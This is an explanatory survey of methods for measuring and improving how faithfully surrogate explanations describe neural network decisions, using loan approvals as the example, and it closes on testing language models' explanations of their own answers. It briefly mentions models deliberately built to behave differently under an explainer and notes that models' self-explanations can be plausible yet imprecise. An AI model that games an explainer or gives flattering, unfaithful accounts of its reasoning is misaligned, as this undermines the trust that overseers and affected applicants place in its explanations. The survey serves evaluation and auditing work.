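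PREMAP starts by limiting the inputs to a box and working out which neurons could be either on or off there. It bounds the output of each of these neurons with two straight lines, one never above the output and one never below it. Combining the lines through all the layers gives a linear formula that never exceeds the network's output in the box. Wherever this formula is above the pass mark, the network's output must be too.

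Take the two-neuron loan network and scores from 650 to 690. The first neuron's output, max(0, c − 660), is never below c − 660. The second neuron's output, max(0, c − 680), is never above (c − 650)/4 in this range. Therefore

output ≥ 0.5 + 0.02 × (c − 660) − 0.02 × (c − 650)/4 = 0.015c − 9.45

The right-hand side is above 0.8 for scores above about 683.3. This proves approval for 6.7 of the 15 points that the network approves, or 44 per cent of the preimage.

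To improve the bound, PREMAP picks a neuron and treats its on and off cases separately. Here, splitting on the second neuron divides the range at 680. Below 680 that neuron contributes nothing, so the lower bound becomes 0.5 + 0.02 × (c − 660), which is above 0.8 from 675 upwards. Above 680 both neurons are on, and the output is exactly 0.9. This one split is enough to prove approval for the whole preimage. Real networks need many more splits, but the program can stop at any time with a smaller set that is still valid.

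Björklund and colleagues tested this on colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, in which a patch of between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixels could take any colours and the rest stayed fixed. The goal was to prove at least 90 per cent of the preimage within ten minutes. On traffic signs, the new version reached this goal in 408 of 500 cases for a network with 900 hidden neurons, compared with 351 for the old version. For a convolutional network with 28,800 neurons in its first layer, the new version succeeded in 358 cases and the old one in 244. The program can also fail on small input spaces. On one of five control tasks, it had proved only 21 per cent of the preimage when time ran out.

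PREMAP proves that every input in its set has the stated output, but it estimates the set's size from random samples, so the paper's description of its quantitative guarantees as exact needs some qualification. The method also treats all inputs in the box as equally likely. Björklund and colleagues leave other distributions and transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to future work.

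### Finding boxes by sampling

Marzari and colleagues accept a small chance of error to avoid proofs. Their program, ε-ProVe, draws a few thousand random points in a box and runs the network on each. It labels the box safe if all the outputs have the desired property and unsafe if none do. Otherwise it halves the box and repeats the test on each half, until the boxes reach a minimum size.

The guarantee uses the same calculation as Ecertify's clean run of queries. If more than 0.5 per cent of a box is unsafe, the chance that 3,500 random points all miss the unsafe part is below 0.995^3500, or about one in 40 million. This is small enough to give 99.9 per cent confidence in up to 10,000 boxes at once. Some results follow, with "safe" meaning that the network never chooses a forbidden output:

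| Network | Features | Safe share, ε-ProVe | Safe share, comparison | Time, ε-ProVe | Time, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 78.5% | 79.1% (exact) | 0.4 s | 234 min |
| Another test network | 2 | 43.7% | 44.5% (exact) | 0.3 s | 196 min |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 64.7% | 67.6% (a million samples) | 61 s | 0.6 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 97.5% | 99.3% (a million samples) | 27 s | 0.6 s |

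For the two larger problems, plain sampling was faster and more accurate than ε-ProVe, since a million samples have a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points. ε-ProVe is worth the extra time only if the assessor wants to know where the safe inputs are. It doesn't need the network's weights because it only queries the network.

Marzari and colleagues also guarantee that the program finds a minimum share of the safe inputs, but this minimum falls quickly as features are added. If the safe inputs form boxes whose sides are at least ten times the minimum length, the guaranteed share is 0.8^d for d features, or 64 per cent for two features and 0.7 per cent for 22. The program found a far larger share than this on the robot.

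### Bounding the disagreement between surrogate and network

An assessor can use these tools on a local explanation by fixing the surrogate and its region, then looking for inputs where the network's output differs from the surrogate's. Marzari and colleagues add an output to the network that calculates the difference between two existing outputs, so the program only has to check the sign of one number. This also works with a linear surrogate g, because f(x) − g(x) is another weighted sum. If the surrogate is a tree, each leaf is a box in which the tree always gives the same answer, so the assessor can search each leaf for inputs to which the network gives the other answer.

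Suppose PREMAP proves agreement on a share A of the region and disagreement on a share D. Then

D ≤ share in disagreement ≤ 1 − A

If A is 93 per cent and D is 2 per cent, the disagreement is between 2 and 7 per cent, so the explanation may or may not meet a threshold of 5 per cent. If more splitting raises A to 96 per cent, the disagreement is at most 4 per cent and the explanation meets the threshold, ignoring the sampling error in PREMAP's estimates of A and D.

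As with Ecertify's boxes, these are shares of the region's volume, not of the real applicants in it. Running the network on those applicants is a simpler way to measure the local loss. But a proof holds for every input in the proved set, no matter how often that input occurs. If the set fills the whole region, the local loss is zero for any population, including next year's applicants. If it fills only part of the region, another lender could, without querying the network, count how many of its own customers fall inside the set.

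The assessor still has to sample the inputs to be explained, and proofs are slow. Proofs for the 900-neuron traffic-sign network took an average of two minutes per case. At that speed, checking one explanation for each of 2,050 applicants would take almost three days on one machine.

### Estimating from structure instead of samples

The local loss is the average of a function that equals 1 where the surrogate and the network disagree and 0 where they agree. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, is looking for ways to calculate averages like this from a network's structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets the goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. ARC is mainly concerned with catastrophic behaviour too rare to show up in a sample.

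Suppose an analysis of the weights shows that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10^−18. Estimating that probability directly would take about 10^18 samples, but about three million are enough to estimate the three conditions separately.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) reached the goal for one kind of network, which has layers of equal width and random, untrained weights. If a single ReLU neuron's input follows a standard bell curve, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, which can be calculated without samples. An average over 1,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.02. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small signals, so its input is again close to a bell curve and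 a similar calculation works for the next layer.

The errors in this approximation build up, so the method also tracks cumulants, numbers that describe a distribution. The simplest are averages and covariances, which measure how neurons vary together. Higher cumulants measure departures from a bell curve. Tracking more of them makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

For networks of width n and fixed depth, Wu and colleagues prove that a version of the method reaches a given high accuracy n times faster than sampling, up to a constant factor. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the tests used ReLU. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did for the same accuracy. It often took longer to run, however, because nobody had optimised it for the hardware, according to the Alignment Research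 Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. It sometimes estimated the probability of a rare event to within 30 per cent, even when the event was 100 times too rare for sampling to detect with a similar amount of arithmetic.

The method doesn't yet work for trained networks such as the bank's. Training can make particular higher cumulants important, and the program would need to know which ones to track. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to supply this information as "advice" that a second program builds up during training. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* announces at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates, but only for random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls the problem for trained networks "remarkably hard". Wu and colleagues also assume that the inputs follow a bell curve, whereas a bank knows the distribution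 of its applicants only through a file of records. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists distributions of this kind among the things that ARC still needs to handle.

The advice would explain the network's structure, but it could be as long as the list of weights and just as incomprehensible, because only the estimating program has to use it. ARC would judge this explanation by the accuracy of the estimates. An explanation that contained only the right average would pass that test, so ARC requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. For the loan network, each question could be about the local loss at a different applicant. A refused applicant would still receive the three-level tree, and the bank would use the unreadable explanation only to calculate how often that tree is wrong.

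## Using the measurement to compare and retrain networks

A bank choosing between two networks for loan decisions could give both the same test and prefer the one with the larger share of explained predictions. If neither share is large enough, a developer could use the unexplained predictions to retrain a network. Zhang and colleagues built algorithms that measure any network a user supplies, then retrained networks on samples the algorithms generated.

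### How often and how easily

Zhang and colleagues start with the example of a customer who asks why the bank rejected her loan but approved someone else's. The people responsible for the network want to be able to answer consistently, so they need to know how often and how easily they can explain its decisions.

According to an article from Singapore Management University, the height of a decision tree measures how easily a network's predictions can be explained. The height is the number of questions on the longest path through the tree. For example, a decision about taking an umbrella might depend on whether the sky is cloudy and whether it rained yesterday, while a loan decision needs a taller tree because it might depend on income, credit rating and existing loans.

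AI Singapore's *Explaining AI with the Right Level of Abstraction*, a page about the wider research project, describes a score that gives the percentage of a model's decisions that users can explain. In AI Singapore's *Explaining AI in a way that isn’t all gobbledygook*, Sun says the aim is to find a handful of concepts that explain most decisions, "say 90%". One of the project's trees showed that the network had refused a woman a loan because she already had one and earned less than $50,000. The network had approved applicants with similar incomes but no existing loan.

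In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a network and builds one tree to approximate it. The height of such a tree depends on the network's most complicated decisions, so a network may need a tall tree even if two questions are enough to explain most of its decisions locally.

Height is easy to compare, but it ignores much of what makes a tree hard to read. Suppose one tree decides 90 per cent of applications after one question and the rest after ten. Its height is 10, but the average application takes only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 questions, fewer than in a tree of height 4 that uses four questions for every application. A refused applicant sees only one path, so its length matters more to them than the height. An auditor reading the whole tree cares more about the number of leaves, which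 can reach 16 at height 4 and 128 at height 7.

An assessor can combine "how often" and "how easily" by keeping the region and error threshold fixed and reporting the explained proportion at several heights. These are invented figures for two loan networks:

| Largest height allowed | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 55% |
| 2 | 66% | 68% |
| 3 | 78% | 75% |
| 4 | 88% | 79% |

A single question can explain more of B's decisions than A's, but trees with up to three levels can explain more of A's. A lender that must give its reasons in a short letter might reasonably choose B.

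### What training does to explainability

Zhang and colleagues tested several networks trained on benchmark datasets and found that the networks' decisions often had low explainability. They see this as consistent with how easy it is to create adversarial samples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network give a different answer. Such samples are often hard to explain.

The connection is plausible, but it depends on how a measure treats rare inputs. There may be an adversarial sample near almost every applicant, which an attacker could find by searching, even if such samples make up only one in 10,000 neighbours. A tree that is wrong about only that one neighbour has a local loss of 0.01 per cent and passes easily. Adversarial samples lower the explained proportion only if they are common among the test cases or if the assessor looks for them.

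Robust training teaches a network to keep its answer when an input changes slightly. Zhang and colleagues found that it does not necessarily make the network's decisions easier to explain. One possible reason is that a network can be stable around most inputs and still have many boundaries.

For example, a network might switch between approval and refusal every 40 points of credit score. For three quarters of scores, a change of up to 5 points never affects the answer. But the region within 100 points of an applicant's score usually contains five switches, which divide it into six bands. A tree of height 2 has at most four leaves, so it can't represent all six. If scores are spread evenly, the tree's local loss is at least 20 per cent.

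Retraining on samples from the researchers' own algorithms worked better, and the retrained models' decisions were easier to explain. The researchers also examined whether they could do this without a significant loss of accuracy. AI Singapore reports that Sun called the results highly encouraging. Sun is one of the developers, so a buyer should ask for figures showing how much both explainability and accuracy changed.

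Retraining can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the answers attached to the new samples. Suppose a tree disagrees with the network on 8 per cent of an applicant's neighbours, and a developer retrains the network on the tree's answers. If the network learns them perfectly, it changes its answer for that 8 per cent. Say 70 per cent of those changed answers were originally right. There are only two possible answers, so the new ones are right in the other 30 per cent of cases, and accuracy in the region falls by 0.08 × (70 − 30) = 3.2 percentage points. If only 40 per cent were originally right, perhaps because the network had learned accidental patterns in its training data, accuracy would rise by 1.6 points.

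Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *TESTSGD*, use a similar combination of rules, sampling and retraining to find discrimination. Their program lists rules about sensitive features such as race, gender and age, and keeps those that apply to a large enough share of the training records. For the group that each rule defines, it estimates

score = | Pr[ favourable answer, inside the group ] − Pr[ favourable answer, outside it ] |

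The training records may be too few for an accurate estimate, so the program adds slightly altered copies of them. One network predicted whether communities had high rates of violent crime. It was 60.7 percentage points more likely to predict a high rate where less than 80 per cent of residents were white and more than 40 per cent of women were divorced. The researchers then generated new samples that met conditions like these and retrained the networks. This reduced the discrimination they had found in all eight models, with a negligible drop in accuracy.

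An assessor could run the same search with "explained" in place of "favourable answer". The assessor might find, for instance, that trees mostly fail for applicants over 50 who want more than $20,000. The developer would then know where to generate samples for retraining, and the bank would know which customers it can't yet give reasons to.

### Comparing two networks on the same inputs

Suppose the bank draws 2,000 applications and tests a three-level tree on each of them for both networks. It gets these invented results:

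| | Explained for B | Unexplained for B |
|---|---|---|
| **Explained for A** | 1,380 | 180 |
| **Unexplained for A** | 120 | 320 |

The explained proportion is 78 per cent for A and 75 per cent for B. The 1,700 applications with the same result for both networks cancel out, so A's lead comes entirely from the other 300:

lead = (180 − 120) / 2,000 = 3 percentage points

margin = 1.96 × √( 180 + 120 − (180 − 120)² / 2,000 ) / 2,000 = 1.7 percentage points

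With 95 per cent confidence, A's true lead is between 1.3 and 4.7 points, a margin of error of 1.7 points either way. If the bank had drawn a separate sample of 2,000 applications for each network, the margin would have been 2.6 points, because one network could have received easier applications by chance. Reducing it to 1.7 points would have taken about 4,800 applications per network.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues can't pair their samples because they compare different groups of people. They add the two groups' error bounds to get a conservative bound for the difference. For example, if each estimate is within 3 points of the truth, the difference is within 6.

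Pairing doesn't correct mistakes in the inner test. Suppose trees explain 75 per cent of each network's predictions, and the test correctly passes 95 per cent of these for both. Suppose also that 20 per cent of A's failing trees pass by luck, compared with 10 per cent of B's, because many of A's have a local loss just above the threshold. This luck gives A a lead of 0.25 × (20 − 10) = 2.5 points, which is most of the 3 points in the example. The bank can check for this by retesting a random selection of both networks' trees on many more neighbours.

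The lender should also compare the two networks' accuracy on the same applications. A network that refuses everyone is useless to a lender, but its explained proportion is 100 per cent because the surrogate "refuse everyone" always matches its predictions.

### Scores that rise for the wrong reasons

A vendor can make its network look better by choosing which settings to report. In the table of tree heights, B's vendor could quote the result for one question, where B leads by 15 points, and A's vendor could quote the result for four levels, where A leads by 9. Even when two networks are equally explainable, a vendor that tries 20 settings with independent results has a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one statistically significant lead for its own network. The true risk is probably lower because results on the same applications overlap, but fixing the settings in advance avoids it altogether.

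Retraining creates a different problem. If a developer retrains the network using samples generated around the 1,000 applications used to test it, the network may become simpler mainly around those applications. The explained proportion might rise from 78 to 92 per cent for them, but only to 84 per cent for new applications from the same file. The correct figure to report is 84 per cent. The assessor should keep the new applications away from the developer and use them only once, because a developer who sees the result and tries again is training on them too.

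Picking the best of several retrained networks also inflates the score. Suppose a developer makes ten versions that all have a true explained proportion of 78 per cent and tests each on its own sample of 1,000 applications. The highest score will average about 80 per cent. Testing the chosen version on a fresh sample removes this bias.

Fresh applications don't help if the network has adapted to the explainer. Slack and colleagues deliberately built models that behaved differently on LIME's artificial neighbours, but retraining on generated samples could have a similar effect by accident. The network's behaviour might become simple on generated neighbours but stay complicated on real ones, which testing on real neighbours would reveal.

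A second explainer, with a different kind of surrogate and a different way of choosing neighbours, provides another check. If the share of predictions explained by trees rises from 78 to 90 per cent while the share explained by linear formulas stays at 60, the network may have become easier to explain only with trees. That can still be an improvement. For example, if the network has learned to use sharp cut-offs for income and credit score, trees can describe it better than linear formulas can, and applicants may find the cut-offs easy to understand. But the bank should then say that its figure applies to trees.

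### Criteria that rank the same reasons differently

Even a perfectly accurate surrogate does not determine which of its features to give an applicant as reasons. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three established criteria for faithfulness can contradict each other. Two of the criteria are the tests that keep or delete the highlighted words of a text. The third, infidelity, applies to explanations that give each feature a number. The evaluator changes some features, uses the numbers to predict how much the model's output will change, and averages the squared errors of these predictions. The proof does not show how often the contradictions occur.

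They also examine a method that researchers at Wells Fargo, an American bank, proposed for choosing which reasons to give when refusing credit. The method compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in risk score among the factors. It switches the factors one at a time from the reference profile's values to the applicant's, and averages each factor's effect over all possible orders.

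In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The method splits the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a letter with two reasons would list late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor listed in the letter. If the bank's record of the applicant's credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason, from reading the letter, to check that record.

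Two criteria can rank possible letters in opposite orders here. By the method's shares, a letter listing late payments and enquiries accounts for 5.5 points, and one listing credit history and late payments accounts for 5. The other criterion is how far the score would fall if the applicant corrected everything in the letter, which is 5.5 points for the first letter and 7 for the second.

Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that the effect of correcting one factor should always decide which factors count. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so this criterion would ignore both. They more definitely favour using someone who only just qualified as the reference profile, because a refusal letter should tell people where they fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers' example instead uses a profile in which every feature has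 a favourable value, at the 75th percentile.

The explained proportion doesn't distinguish between such letters, because it counts the refusal as explained whenever the surrogate matches the network. A bank that also wants to score the reasons has to choose and justify a criterion. Otherwise, a vendor could pick whichever one favours its network. Shanklin and colleagues also cite earlier work on how ambiguity lets providers choose explanations that are hard to contest.

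### Checking explanations by changing the inputs

Nobody has a list of the correct reasons for a network's predictions. Metamorphic testing, a technique from software engineering, works without one by checking whether a program's outputs change as expected when its inputs change. For example, if an explanation ranks income above age, a change in income should affect the prediction more than an equally large change in age.

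Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested five such relations. A Rashomon set is a group of models that predict about equally well but may do so for different reasons. For each of two datasets, on Californian house prices and wine quality, the researchers trained 85 models and kept those whose error was within 15 per cent of the best. This left 16 models for housing and 27 for wine. They explained the models' predictions for 50 test inputs with SHAP and LIME. The table shows how often each relation failed:

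| Expected relation | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked feature affects the prediction more than the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, changing it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If their top features differ, each model is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
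| Changing an "unimportant" feature has little effect on the prediction or the explanation | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their ratings | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The explanations usually identified which of two extremes mattered more, but they were much less reliable about how much features mattered. Their full rankings were also less accurate than the top row suggests. On the wine data, the correlation between a feature's rating and its measured effect was only about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match and random ratings give 0.

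An explanation can be correct even when a relation fails, as Spieker and colleagues point out. In the earlier loan example, the network's output levels off at a credit score of 690. For an applicant with a score of 720, SHAP can correctly attribute much of the approval to the credit score, because the average applicant has a lower one. But adding ten points to that score wouldn't change the output, so changing a feature at the bottom of SHAP's ranking could easily have a larger effect.

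SHAP gave two models different top features in 10 to 12 per cent of cases. In roughly seven out of ten of these, the models did not differ in sensitivity as the explanations implied. This is close to the rate expected by chance. The implied difference requires two conditions to hold at once, and if they were independent and each held half the time, at least one would fail in 75 per cent of cases. Many of the differences between explanations therefore probably came from SHAP and not from the models.

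LIME ranked the same feature highest for both models in nearly every pair. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether the models depended most on the same feature or LIME missed the differences between them. This uncertainty limits what a second explainer can prove, since two networks can look alike only because the explainer misses their differences.

The failure rates may not carry over to neural networks. Spieker and colleagues trained some, but none was accurate enough to stay in the comparison, and all the remaining models were built from decision trees. The rates also depend on how far the program shifts each feature, a distance they chose after preliminary runs. Still, for a network with eight features, the basic check needs only eight extra queries per applicant to measure the effect of every feature. A bank could run it before and after retraining, as a test the developer had not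 trained the network to pass.

### Explanations written by language models

Three-level trees are poorly suited to a model that reads and writes whole pages of text. When ChatGPT was new, Sun told AI Singapore that finding meaningful concepts for such large models was "basically impossible right now". But language models can write explanations of their own answers, and an assessor can test these much as they would test surrogates.

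Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2023, in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* A reader uses the model's explanation to predict its answers to altered questions, and the assessor compares these predictions with the model's actual answers. Suppose a language model recommends refusing a loan and explains that the applicant's debts exceed half their income. A reader would expect the same answer if the applicant had a different employer. If the model recommends approval after that change, the explanation has failed on that question. The reader can't predict the answer for an applicant without debts, because the model might have other reasons to refuse.

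Chen and colleagues measure precision, the share of the reader's predictions that are correct, and generality, which is higher when the explanation allows predictions for more varied questions. Precision corresponds to fidelity, and generality plays a role similar to the region's size. An explanation that repeats all the details of the application could be very precise but would have almost no generality.

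"Do Models Explain Themselves?" found that models' explanations had low precision, and that more plausible explanations were not more precise. The models tested, including GPT-4, are now several generations old, so the finding is weak evidence about the precision of current ones. The lack of a link between plausibility and precision still matters for retraining, because a developer who rewards a model for explanations that people like can raise their ratings without making them better predictors of the model's answers.

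To compare two language models, an assessor could draw 2,000 questions, test each model's explanations on altered versions of them, and use the same paired calculation as for the loan networks. Each explanation would need at least 59 correct predictions in a row to pass, like an anchor that must reach 95 per cent precision. That makes 118,000 predictions per model, too many for human readers, so another language model would probably have to make them.

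This reader may be able to guess many answers without the explanation, so the assessor should ask it to predict the same answers with and without it. If the reader is right 95 per cent of the time with the explanation and 93 per cent without, the explanation has added only 2 percentage points.
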